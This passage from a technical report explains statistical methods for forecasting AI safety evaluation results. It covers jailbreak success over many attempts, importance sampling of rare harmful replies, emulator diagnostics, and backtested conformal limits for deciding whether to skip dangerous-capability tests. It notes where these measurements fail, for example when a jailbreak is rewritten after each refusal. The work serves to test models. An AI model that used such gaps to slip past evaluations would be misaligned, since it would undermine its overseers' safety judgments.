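With *α* = 1 and *β* = 99, for example, the average success rate is 1% and the formula reduces to *k*/(*k* + 99). It predicts at least one success on 50% of tasks within 100 attempts and on 91% within 1,000. If every task had a success probability of exactly 1%, the figures would be 63% and almost 100%. Both cases give a 1% success rate when each task gets one attempt, but they differ at 100 attempts because the beta distribution includes many tasks with probabilities far below 1%.

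The hardest tasks therefore largely determine the prediction when *k* is large. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. This helps distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. If half the tasks are easy and half impossible, the share solved can never exceed 50%, but if every task gets the same number of attempts, the predicted share stays too high until many attempts have been made.

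Kazdan and colleagues checked the method against records of 10,000 attempts per task on programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaks. They predicted success over 10 to 1,000 attempts from much smaller samples. Their predictions were closer to the real results than those of the other methods across the models and datasets, and for some models their squared error was less than a tenth as large.

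The method avoids the noise that comes from fitting a line to ten extreme scores, because every task contributes to the curve. It also avoids the error from missing kinds of input, but only because it doesn't estimate anything about tasks outside the list. However, it assumes that the beta distribution fits the probabilities, particularly close to zero, where a small sample provides the least evidence. If the distribution has the wrong shape, more attempts won't remove the resulting error.

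It also assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays fixed. Someone who rewrites a jailbreak after each refusal breaks both assumptions and may succeed much sooner than predicted. The records also couldn't measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers need predictions for far more attempts.

### Making rare replies common and correcting for it

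Another approach is to estimate a rare probability directly, with fewer samples. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws replies from a substitute that produces the rare outcome more often. The evaluator then corrects for this by weighting each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute.

Suppose the substitute gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. The real model's estimated probability of a harmful reply is then 0.20/2,000, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 replies from the real model would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one such failure. Drawing 500 from the substitute would produce about 100, which can then be weighted and counted.

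*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, using altered versions of the target model as the substitutes. The method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also show that testing one reply per prompt can miss many failures. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, complied with 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when it gave its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

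For the prompts in the test, importance sampling avoids both extrapolation, with its assumption of a straight tail, and Jones and colleagues' shortcut of using one fixed sentence to represent every harmful reply. The main added assumption is that the substitute fails in the same ways as the real model. If the substitute almost never produces one of the real model's kinds of failure, a typical sample will miss it and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge that recognises harmful replies. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, for example if an agent can act on real systems.

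A precise estimate for one prompt doesn't hold for others, even close paraphrases. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't designed to trick the target model. In some cases, rewording alone changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Evaluators without access to the weights can instead search for the worst prompts in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those with the most severe results. They then generate variations with results at least as severe, and repeat the process. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive levels, the probability that a random prompt reaches the final level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability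 of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a formula generates their prompts from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar product of conditional probabilities. It also proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates of the same size.

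Importance sampling can also provide the probabilities needed to forecast risk on new prompts. If *F* is the share of prompts with a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds the limit is 1 − *F*^*n*. With *F* = 99.9% and *n* = 1,000, this chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their reworded requests and reliably predicted the highest risk among the other 70%.

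However, they divided the requests at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, and the second part was only about twice the size of the first. Better estimates of *p* would make the points on Jones and colleagues' line more accurate, but they wouldn't add kinds of attack missing from the test. To reduce that error, the evaluator has to collect more varied prompts, especially from recent real use and from people trying to break the model.

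## Testing whether an emulator is valid

An emulator's prediction can be wrong, and so can its estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. Anyone judging the chance that a prediction is off by ten points needs to check both. Statisticians have developed tests of both for emulators of scientific simulators, and most of these tests work for emulators of language models with some changes.

### What a Gaussian process assumes

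The usual kind of emulator is a Gaussian process, which treats a simulator's outputs as jointly normal, with stronger correlations between outputs at closer settings. Its builder chooses a mean function for the overall trend, often a straight line in each input. The training runs then determine a variance, which measures how far outputs stray from the trend, and a correlation length *ψ* for each input, which measures how quickly outputs become unrelated as settings move apart. With one input, a common choice for the correlation between outputs at settings *x* and *x*′ is exp(−((*x* − *x*′)/*ψ*)²). Outputs at settings 0.1 apart then have a correlation of 0.84 if *ψ* is 0.24, and 0.73 if it is 0.18. If *ψ* is too long, the emulator gives too much weight to nearby runs and understates the uncertainty between them.

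### Fresh runs and standardised errors

*Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) sets out a series of tests for these faults. The MUCM project's guide, *Procedure* (mogp-emulator), arranges the tests into steps.

Testing starts with new simulator runs, because an emulator of a deterministic simulator matches its training runs exactly, so those runs can't reveal a fault. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple curve. Holding back some of the training runs for testing is possible but second best. Statisticians usually spread training runs evenly over the inputs, so no subset of them makes a very good test. The mogp-emulator guide recommends choosing the input settings for the test runs after building the emulator.

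The test settings should cover the whole region where someone will use the emulator. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, warn that an emulator can be accurate on average and still fail in the small region that matters, because a sparse set of runs may miss that region. For a safety evaluator, the region that matters is around the threshold. Testing the emulator on ten models that all score below 5% gives little evidence of its accuracy near 20%.

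For each test run, the evaluator computes the standardised error:

(real output − predicted output) / stated standard deviation.

If the emulator is valid, these errors behave roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution, so about five in every 100 test runs should produce an error larger than 2 in size by chance. The guide suggests looking for errors larger than 3 and for patterns among the rest.

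### Errors that move together

Standardised errors aren't independent. If an emulator's prediction is too low at one setting, it is probably too low at a similar setting, and the emulator's own correlations determine how closely the two errors should agree. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. If *y* is the list of real outputs, *m* the list of predictions and *V* the emulator's covariance matrix, the distance is

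*M* = (*y* − *m*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*y* − *m*).

When the errors are uncorrelated, *M* is just the sum of the squared standardised errors. For two standardised errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ with correlation *ρ*, it is

*M* = (*e*₁² − 2*ρe*₁*e*₂ + *e*₂²)/(1 − *ρ*²).

If *ρ* is 0.9, two errors of +1.5 give a distance of 2.4, close to the expected value of 2. Errors of +1.5 and −1.5 give a distance of 45, although neither is large on its own. The distance is large because the two outputs should rise and fall together, but their errors have opposite signs.

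If the emulator is valid, the distance *M* has an expected value equal to the number of test runs. It follows a scaled F distribution, which approaches the chi-squared distribution as the number of training runs grows. The mogp-emulator guide treats a distance beyond the upper or lower 5% point as a hint of failure and one beyond the 0.1% point as clear evidence. A very large distance suggests that the emulator's stated uncertainty is too small, and a very small distance suggests that it is too large.

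Bastos and O'Hagan give an example of an invalid emulator that passes simpler checks. They fitted it to 20 runs of a function with two inputs and tested it on 25 more. The squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 results were inside their 95% intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, whereas for a valid emulator it would average 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4. The individual errors were about the size expected, but they didn't vary together in the way the emulator's correlations implied.

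### Locating the fault

The Mahalanobis distance can show that something is wrong but not what. To find the cause, Bastos and O’Hagan split it into pivoted Cholesky errors, one for each test run. They put the run with the largest stated variance first. The next is the run with the most variance left once the first result is known, and so on. Each Cholesky error is then

(the run's error − the error expected from the earlier runs) / the standard deviation that remains.

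These errors are uncorrelated, and their squares add up to *M*.

The order helps identify the fault. Early in the sequence, the emulator has little information beyond its overall variance, so large errors there suggest that this variance is too small. By the end, the emulator predicts each output almost entirely from its neighbours, so large errors there suggest that it relies on them too much, usually because a correlation length is too long.

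In the two-input example, the two largest Cholesky errors came near the end, and both occurred at low values of the first input. Bastos and O'Hagan added the 25 test runs and five new ones to the training data, and the fitted correlation length for that input fell from 0.24 to 0.18. On 30 fresh test runs, the distance was 51.1, while the expected value was 30 with a standard deviation of 10.2. The emulator was still somewhat overconfident, but much less than before.

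The table combines their advice with that of the guide.

| Pattern in the test errors | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One very large error on its own | Unusual behaviour near that setting | Make a few more runs nearby |
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | Wrong trend | Change the mean function |
| Much more variable errors in one region | Output varies more there than elsewhere | Add runs there, allow a separate variance or transform the output |
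| Large errors everywhere, or large Cholesky errors early | Variance too small | Refit with more runs |
| Large errors close to training runs, or large Cholesky errors late | Correlation length too long | Add runs close to existing ones |
| Unusually small errors everywhere | Variance too large | Refit with more runs |

Bastos and O'Hagan advise caution with such readings, because all the parts of an emulator interact and one fault can look like another.

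### What to do after a failure

The usual remedy is to add the test runs to the training data and rebuild the emulator, perhaps with a different trend. The rebuilt emulator needs new test runs, because it has been fitted to the old ones.

Sometimes no new runs are available. Bastos and O'Hagan tested an emulator of a simulator that computes how plants reflect light, using 150 training runs and 100 test runs. The Mahalanobis distance was 750, against an expected value of about 100, and only 80% of the results were inside their 95% intervals. The errors became much more variable when one input passed a certain value. Bastos and O'Hagan couldn't run the simulator themselves, so they moved 50 randomly chosen test runs into the training data, allowed the trend to curve with that input and emulated the logarithm of the output. On the other 50 runs, the distance was 63.9, against an expected 50,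 and 94% of the results were inside their intervals. This retest makes the emulator look slightly better than it is, because those 50 runs had also helped to reveal the fault.

An emulator can fail these tests and still be useful. If its predicted standard deviation is 0.1 points and its prediction is off by 0.5 points, the standardised error is 5, but few decisions depend on half a point. An emulator that passes can still be useless, for example if it correctly predicts a standard deviation of 20 points when the decision depends on five points. Passing also doesn't prove validity, and the mogp-emulator guide warns that later use may still uncover problems.

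### A worked example with five models

In an invented example, an emulator that predicts scores on a hacking test is fitted without five past models. It gives each prediction a standard deviation of 4 points. The last column gives the Cholesky errors if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

| Model | Predicted | Real | Signed error | Standardised error | Cholesky error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
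| A | 12% | 14% | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 20% | 25% | +5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| C | 35% | 44% | +9 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| D | 50% | 61% | +11 | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| E | 64% | 77% | +13 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

Model A's standardised error was 0.5, and its correlation with model B is 0.5, so the evaluator expects an error of 0.25 for B. The remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. B's standardised error was 1.25, so its Cholesky error is (1.25 − 0.25)/0.87, or about 1.2. All five models have the same stated variance and the same correlations, so the pivoting rule doesn't favour any order. The table lists the weakest model first, so large errors at the end are not evidence about the correlation length here.

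If the errors are independent, the distance is the sum of the squared standardised errors:

0.25 + 1.56 + 5.06 + 7.56 + 10.56 = 25.0.

With five test models, a valid emulator's distance would average 5 and exceed 20.5 only once in 1,000 tests, so this distance is clear evidence of failure. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the distance falls to 16.7, because related models are more likely to miss in the same direction. That is still beyond the 5% point of 11.1, but not the 0.1% point of 20.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the distance rises to 29.8, because errors that closely related should be nearly equal, and these range from 0.5 to 3.25.

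The verdict therefore depends on a correlation that five models can't establish. The steady rise in error from the weakest model to the strongest is more informative, but neither figure takes it into account, since both would be the same if model A had the largest error and model E the smallest. If the emulator were valid and every pair of errors equally correlated, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, so an exact rise would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring, whatever the correlation. An exact fall would have been just as striking, so 1 in 60 is a fairer figure.

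The emulator underestimated every model's hacking ability, and the gap grew from 2 points to 13 as the models got stronger. The next model will probably be stronger still, so the emulator is likely to underestimate it by even more. Underestimates are the more serious error here because they make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

The emulator underestimates every model, so its trend needs to change. Doubling the standard deviation to 8 would reduce the sum of squares to 6.25 and allow the emulator to pass, but its predictions would still be too low. Multiplying each prediction by 1.22 leaves no error larger than 1.3 points. However, the evaluator chose that factor using these five models, so it can't be tested on them, and it turns any prediction above 82% into a score above 100%. A curve that flattens near 100% would be more sensible, though it would also need to be tested on other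 models.

### Random outputs

Because a language model's outputs are random, a prediction has two sources of uncertainty. The emulator may be wrong about the model's average score, and a single run may differ from that average. If the standard deviation of 4 points in the example covered only uncertainty about the average, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3, the combined standard deviation would be √(4² + 3²), or 5. The sum of squares would then be 16.0 instead of 25.0, so the emulator would look less overconfident, but the errors would still rise with the models' strength.

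Baker and colleagues show how the two sources can be confused, using a test function that combines waves with random noise. One emulator missed most of the waves and counted them as extra noise. On 50 single runs, the standard diagnostics showed no clear problem, because the inflated noise estimate made the emulator's errors look ordinary.

The researchers then spent 50 runs differently, on ten settings with five runs each. This let them test the emulator's mean and variance separately. Let *r* be the number of runs at a setting, *ȳ* their average and *s* their standard deviation. If the predicted mean *m* is exactly right,

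(*ȳ* − *m*)√*r*/*s*

follows a t distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom. If the predicted noise variance *σ*² is right, (*r* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with the same number. They also allowed for the emulator's uncertainty about the mean. Two of the ten averages were outside their 95% intervals, one of them so far out that it would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The emulator's variance was too high at nine of the ten settings.

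An emulator of a language model can make the same mistake. For example, it might give every task a 50% chance of success when the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. With one attempt per task, about half succeed, as predicted. Five attempts per task would reveal the error, because every task would have five identical results, whereas only one in 16 would if the chance really were 50%. METR's mixed results for GPT-5 suggest that this is a realistic danger.

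Baker and colleagues recommend ten test settings per input and four runs at each setting, or 120 runs for three inputs. Two runs at each setting are enough if the evaluator is checking only the mean and variance. The evaluator needs to check both for the score on a whole test, but only the chance of success for a single pass-or-fail task, because that chance determines the variance.

Which of an emulator's failures matter depends on how it will be used. Baker and colleagues also emulated the energy use of a hospital building under random weather. At 50 test settings, only one average was outside its 95% interval, but the variance was much too low at eight. That emulator would be adequate for predicting average energy use but not for predicting how often use will exceed some limit. An evaluator estimating the chance that one run will cross a safety threshold also needs an emulator that gets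 the variance right.

### Few models and related models

People who evaluate language models rarely have many models to spare for testing an emulator, and a small test can easily miss a fault. Suppose an emulator's errors are 1.5 times as large as predicted. With five independent test models, the distance would exceed its 5% critical value only about 43% of the time. With 30, it would do so about 93% of the time.

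Having few training models also makes failure harder to establish. The 5% and 0.1% limits in the worked example, 11.1 and 20.5, assume that the evaluator knows the right standard deviation. If the evaluator estimated it by fitting a straight line to 12 past models, the limits would come from a scaled F distribution and rise to 13.3 and 41.9. A distance of 25.0 would then exceed only the 5% limit, so it would suggest failure but not establish it.

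Evaluators can use the same models for both fitting and testing by hiding each one in turn, refitting the emulator on the rest and predicting the hidden score. Baker and colleagues accept this method when runs are scarce. But most of the hidden models will have both weaker and stronger models in the training data, so the method mainly tests interpolation. A prediction interval for a new, stronger model needs a different kind of check.

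If an evaluator hides one model but keeps its siblings in the training data, the emulator trains on results close to the ones it must predict. Hiding the whole family at once better tests how it would perform on an unfamiliar family. When calculating the Mahalanobis distance, the evaluator should assume that errors are more correlated between siblings than between models from different developers. Five models have ten pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from five errors, so it makes sense to calculate the distance under several plausible assumptions and see whether the verdict changes.

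An emulator's errors can also be correlated across tests. If a new model is stronger than expected, an emulator may underestimate its scores in hacking, biology and persuasion together, so five models with four scores each don't provide 20 independent checks. *Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (Overstall and Woods, 2016) extends Bastos and O'Hagan's tests to simulators with several outputs. Its simulator models a relief mission in Sicily after an earthquake and an eruption of Mount Etna, and gives the number of casualties on each of five days. The paper's overall test allows for correlations between runs and between the outputs of one run. Another check counts how many results fall inside the emulator's intervals, since too few suggests that the intervals are too narrow.

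### Changes between versions

A scientific simulator stays the same until someone changes its code, but a company can change a language model's behaviour without renaming the model, or change the software that serves it. An emulator that passed its tests in July may therefore be wrong in September, even if the evaluator built it correctly.

There is little direct evidence on how often this invalidates a surrogate. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, a study of groups of language-model agents, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured some of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses about two months after the others. They note that the model could have changed in between, even though its identifier stayed the same.

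An evaluator can check whether a model has changed since its emulator was built by repeating a fixed set of inputs. When building the emulator, the evaluator runs these inputs more than once to measure how much the model's choices normally vary. In one study, GPT-5.4 mini received the same 48 inputs in two separate batches, and the comparison covered how often it chose each of three actions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average difference between batches was 0.092, which gives an idea of the normal variation. A later difference well above this level suggests that the model has changed and that the emulator needs new tests. This check takes far fewer runs than a full audit of a surrogate in use, but it can miss changes that affect only other inputs.

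A surrogate validated with one prompt template needs testing again if the template changes, because wording also affects the responses. When Ezaki and colleagues described the same states in different ways, the responses differed by 0.344 on average, nearly four times the variation between batches. Adding irrelevant text to one description changed the responses by 0.414 on average.

### Climate emulators

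Climate science already uses emulators to inform important decisions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used them throughout its Sixth Assessment Report, published from 2021. *The Role of Climate Model Emulators in IPCC AR6*, a workshop report, states that they produced hundreds of projections central to the assessment. These emulators are simplified climate models rather than Gaussian processes, but they also estimate quickly what a full model of the Earth system would produce, with a range of uncertainty.

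*Increased Importance of Earth System Model Emulators* describes how scientists prepared the emulators MAGICC, FaIR, OSCAR and CICERO-SCM. They calibrated and checked each emulator against several constraints at once, so that a good match on one couldn't hide a bad match on another. The constraints included the warming observed so far, projections for standard scenarios and the IPCC's assessed ranges for key physical quantities. The working group on physical science then passed the calibrated emulators to the group on reducing emissions, which had to sort about 1,200 emission scenarios, too many for full models to run, by the warming they would cause.

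The IPCC used other evidence to assess the ranges that the emulators were calibrated to match. An emulator's agreement with those ranges therefore shows that the calibration worked, not that the ranges are right. Likewise, an evaluator who tunes an emulator to reproduce a language model's past scores can learn little from how well it reproduces them.

Emulators are also less trustworthy for scenarios that no full model has run, yet people use them largely to explore those scenarios. PreventionWeb's *Simple climate models present a complex challenge* quotes Jackson, a researcher who studied one emulator's temperature projections and concluded that such results "need careful interpretation", especially when no complex model's results are available for comparison.

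Emulators that have passed the same checks can still disagree near a threshold. The IPCC used MAGICC to sort the scenarios into eight categories of warming, and 97 fell in the lowest. Two other emulators would have put 203 and 521 there. Many scenarios were close to the boundary, so small differences in predicted temperature moved many of them across it. An evaluator with two validated emulators should therefore check whether both lead to the same decision, as well as whether their predictions are close.

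### Surrogates for agents that respond to one another

When a surrogate replaces an agent within a longer run, each action it predicts changes the situation for its next prediction. A surrogate that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that the real model would never have reached.

Ezaki and colleagues tested surrogates under these conditions. In their simulation, 17 agents occupy positions on a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of where the others are and chooses to move forward, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model. They tried three formats for the description: a summary in six numbers, and two tables that divide the circle into 24 parts and differ only in how they label the parts. For each format, they fitted a surrogate to predict the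 probability that GPT-5.4 mini chooses each action.

They tested the surrogates at four levels:

1. **Repeatability.** Do the fitted responses hold when the researchers measure the same inputs again in a separate batch?
2. **Held-out inputs.** Can the surrogate predict responses to artificial inputs that weren't in its training data at all?
3. **Coverage.** Are the states that the agents themselves produce similar to training inputs, and did the model respond consistently to those inputs?
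4. **New runs.** Can the surrogate, with no further changes, predict the course of new runs with real language-model agents?

All three surrogates passed on held-out inputs. Only the one for the six-number summary had adequate coverage, so the researchers stopped work on the other two before starting new runs. None of the 36 states they examined for one of the tables had adequate support in the training data, and 5.3% of 1,430 states did for the other.

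The second of those results shows why similarity alone is a poor test of coverage. Every state had an exact match in the training data, so a check based only on distance would have passed them all. But in 64.4% of cases, the model's responses to the closest training inputs were too inconsistent for the surrogate to learn from. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was missing information in the surrogate's inputs, random variation or a change in the model over time.

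The surviving surrogate also had a fault that the held-out inputs hadn't revealed. In 30 states taken from real runs, the language model always moved, but the surrogate gave it an average 13% chance of staying still. The surrogate had correctly learned that the model tends to stay when the others form two balanced groups, but wrongly extended this to less balanced states. The researchers added a rule to separate the two cases, which reduced the average to 3%.

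They then froze the revised surrogate and compared it with 44 new runs, which took 55,600 calls to the language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.057 lower than the original's for the share of agents that moved and 0.013 lower for how closely the agents ended up aligned, but not every outcome improved. These figures compare the two versions of the surrogate, so they don't establish that it is accurate enough to replace the language model. The agents also had no memory or goals and chose among only three actions. An agent in a hacking test can type any command, so covering the states it might produce would be much harder.

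## Putting a number on the extrapolation error

The tests for emulators mostly check predictions within the range of past models, but a new frontier model is often stronger than all of them. To decide whether a forecast is good enough, an evaluator needs to estimate how far the real result could exceed it. The most direct evidence is how large the surrogate's errors would have been on past models when those models were new.

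### Backtesting on past releases

In a backtest, the surrogate predicts past models using only data that existed before their release. An evaluator can run one as follows:

1. Write down the surrogate's inputs, type of curve and elicitation method before starting. Someone who tries ten curves and keeps the one with the smallest errors will make the surrogate look better than it is.
2. Sort the past models by release date, fit the surrogate on the earliest ones and predict the next. Then add that model's real result to the data, refit, and repeat up to the latest model.
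3. Repeat the backtest, leaving out all of the developer's other models before each prediction. Then repeat it leaving out the whole previous generation, which simulates a larger jump in ability.
4. Record each signed error (the real result minus the prediction), and do the same for a baseline such as the previous model's score.
5. Record how far each model was from the fitted data, and plot the signed errors against that distance.

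A simple way to measure how far a model lies beyond the fitted range is to subtract the highest benchmark score in the fit from the model's score. Suppose the errors average +1 point for models 2 points beyond the range and +9 for models 8 points beyond it. A straight line through these averages gives an error of about +14 for a model 12 points beyond. This estimate is itself an extrapolation, but it is more sensible than the average of all the errors, which would be +5 if the two groups were the same size.

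### Why random hold-out is too optimistic

Hiding past models at random mainly tests interpolation. If an evaluator hides 34 models one at a time, only one of the 34 predictions is for a model stronger than all the others. The fit also includes models released after the hidden one.

The regression that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable for stronger models shows that the error depends on how far a target is from the models used to fit it. They fitted it only on models with below 80% accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test. It still beat a plain average for targets similar to those models, but its predictions became much worse for targets above 80%.

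*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) reports a related contrast on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. A predictor given results with up to two worked examples in the prompt could predict results with three, explaining over 90% of the variation. Predicting the results of larger models remained difficult. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers gave the predictor 10% of the test data. A random hold-out helps a surrogate in a similar way, because the training data includes cases much like the hidden ones.

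### From past errors to a limit

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns a list of past errors into a prediction interval. Suppose an evaluator has nine past errors and will learn a tenth. If the ten errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error has a one in ten chance of being the largest. There is therefore a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the largest of the nine.

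Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give the general rule. For a limit that holds with probability 1 − *α*, sort the *n* past errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With nine errors and a 90% limit, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the limit is the largest error. With eight errors, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so eight errors are too few to set a 90% limit.

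The rule doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. It also works for a poor surrogate, whose large past errors produce a high limit. Full conformal prediction refits the surrogate for every possible value of the new result. Using backtested errors is simpler but approximate, partly because the surrogate had less data for its early predictions than it will have for the next one.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of past errors. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, then for about 39% of sets of nine, a new error has more than a 10% chance of exceeding the largest error in the set. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that this chance is at most 10% needs 29 past errors instead of nine.

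The 90% is also an average over different kinds of model. If five in six releases are minor updates and the rest are major new models, the intervals could contain the result for 98% of the updates but only 50% of the new models, and still reach 90% overall. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a method valid for every distribution cannot guarantee 90% for each kind of case separately unless its intervals are too wide to be useful.

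### The invented example with nine past releases

The invented company from the skip rule has a test of 1,000 cyber tasks and must add safeguards if a model solves 20% or more. Its surrogate forecasts 10% for the target model. Suppose a backtest on nine past releases gave these signed errors, sorted by size:

−3, −1, 0, +1, +2, +4, +5, +7 and +11 points.

The 90% limit on the next error is the largest of these, +11, so the upper limit on the score is 10 + 11 = 21%. That is above the threshold, so the company can't skip the full evaluation.

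The errors also give a rough estimate of the chance that the model crosses the threshold. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it has a 20% chance of exceeding +7 and a 10% chance of exceeding +11. An error of +10 would put the model at the threshold, so the chance of crossing it is between 10% and 20%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as paying for a full run, the skip rule allows skipping the run only when this chance is at most 5%.

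A slightly better record wouldn't have been enough either. If the largest error had been +9, the 90% limit would have been 19%, but the company needs a 95% limit to meet the 5% rule. A 95% limit requires at least 19 past releases, a 99% limit requires 99, and a 99.9% limit requires 999, which would take 83 years at one release a month.

The company can't solve this by treating each release's errors on different tests as independent, because those errors tend to be correlated.

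The company could instead assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. After allowing for uncertainty in their average and spread, it would then estimate from the nine errors about an 8% chance of an error of +10 or more, which is still too high. The same assumption gives a 99.9% limit of about 33.5% on the score, but that figure depends heavily on the shape of the normal curve far beyond any error the company has seen.

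### When the largest error is also the latest

Suppose the +11 came from the most recent release. The largest of nine exchangeable errors has a one in nine chance of being the latest, so this alone is weak evidence that the surrogate is getting worse. But the company should still find out why the forecast missed.

If the cause was a new training method that the target model shares, only one of the nine errors comes from comparable conditions, which is too few to set a 90% limit. If the cause was a fault in the test run, the company may want to discard that error, but the remaining eight would also be too few.

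The case is much clearer if all nine errors occurred in the order listed, rising with every release. Exchangeable errors would rise every time in only 1 of 362,880 orderings, so the 21% limit would no longer be credible. A straight line through the errors rises by 1.55 points per release and predicts an error of +10.6 points for the next one. The expected score is then 20.6%, already above the threshold. Allowing for scatter around the line and uncertainty in the line itself, the 90% limit is about 22.4%.

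Real records are rarely this regular. With only nine releases, a moderate trend could be hard to distinguish from chance, so it makes sense to calculate the limit with and without the trend and use the higher one.

### A regression of GPQA on SWE-bench

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, provides a real example of an interval around a predicted score. Amin fitted a straight line to the scores of 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The line predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, from its score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified:

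GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

The correlation is 0.72, so the programming scores account for about half the variation in the science scores. The root-mean-square error is 8.2 points, and Amin gives a 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points. If a dangerous-capability test were no easier to predict, a model with a forecast score of 10% could actually score 26%.

The interval is too narrow in one respect. Its half-width is about twice the root-mean-square error, so it covers the scatter of models around the line but not uncertainty in the line itself. The textbook regression interval, which Tibshirani and colleagues also describe, covers both. With one input, its half-width is

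*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*).

Here *s* measures the scatter around the line, *n* is the number of models and *t* comes from the t distribution. *x* is the new model's input, *x̄* is the average of the fitted inputs, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The last term widens the interval as *x* gets further from *x̄*.

For Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% on SWE-bench, applying this formula to Amin's published scores gives an interval of ±18.0 points instead of ±16.2. The correction is small because 34 models determine a straight line fairly well. The formula doesn't account for possible curvature in the true relationship.

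The textbook interval and the conformal interval fail for different reasons. If the relationship is a straight line with normal scatter of constant size, the textbook interval contains the new model's result with the stated probability, even when that model is far outside the data. The conformal interval needs neither a straight line nor normal scatter, but it does require the new model to be exchangeable with the past ones. Both sets of assumptions are doubtful when the new model is much stronger than the past ones.

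Amin also held out each of four developers in turn and made predictions for its models using all other developers' models. The table compares the average absolute error of these predictions with the average error when the developer's own models were included in the fit. The averages are calculated from the errors Amin lists for individual models.

| Developer | In the fit | Held out |
|---|---|---|
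| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Google | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 10.2 | 12.4 |

Holding out the developer raised the average error across the four from 7.3 points to 9.2. Most of the models in this test still scored within the range of the others, so the increase comes mainly from differences between developers rather than from predicting stronger models.

Five models released after Amin's cut-off all fell inside the interval and within 3 points of the line. This is encouraging but a weak test of extrapolation, because four of the five had programming scores within the fitted range. One of the four, GLM-5.1, had exactly the same scores as its predecessor, which was already in the fit. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was outside the range, by 6.7 points. Its predicted science score was 91.3% and its interval extended to 107.5%, so no score could have fallen above the interval.

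A symmetric interval also hides the direction of the errors. No model in the fit scored more than 11.2 points above the line, but Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 26.2 points below it. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator would want a separate upper limit based on signed errors.

### BenchPress's estimate of its own reliability

A single interval width for every prediction ignores the fact that some scores are easier to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained a small neural network to estimate how large BenchPress's error would be for each missing score. The network learns from hidden scores for which the real error is known, and it uses two kinds of information:

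- **Disagreement among predictors.** The researchers predict the same score with 15 methods or settings and measure how much the answers vary.
- **Data support.** They count how many scores the table has for the model and the benchmark, and measure how closely each resembles its nearest match. They also include typical scores and how widely the benchmark's scores vary.

The network outputs a risk score, where a higher value means a larger expected error. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest risk, 2.51 for the lowest two-fifths, and 3.10 for the lowest three-fifths, compared with about 4.6 for all predictions. An evaluator could use the risk scores to decide which benchmarks to run and which predicted scores to accept.

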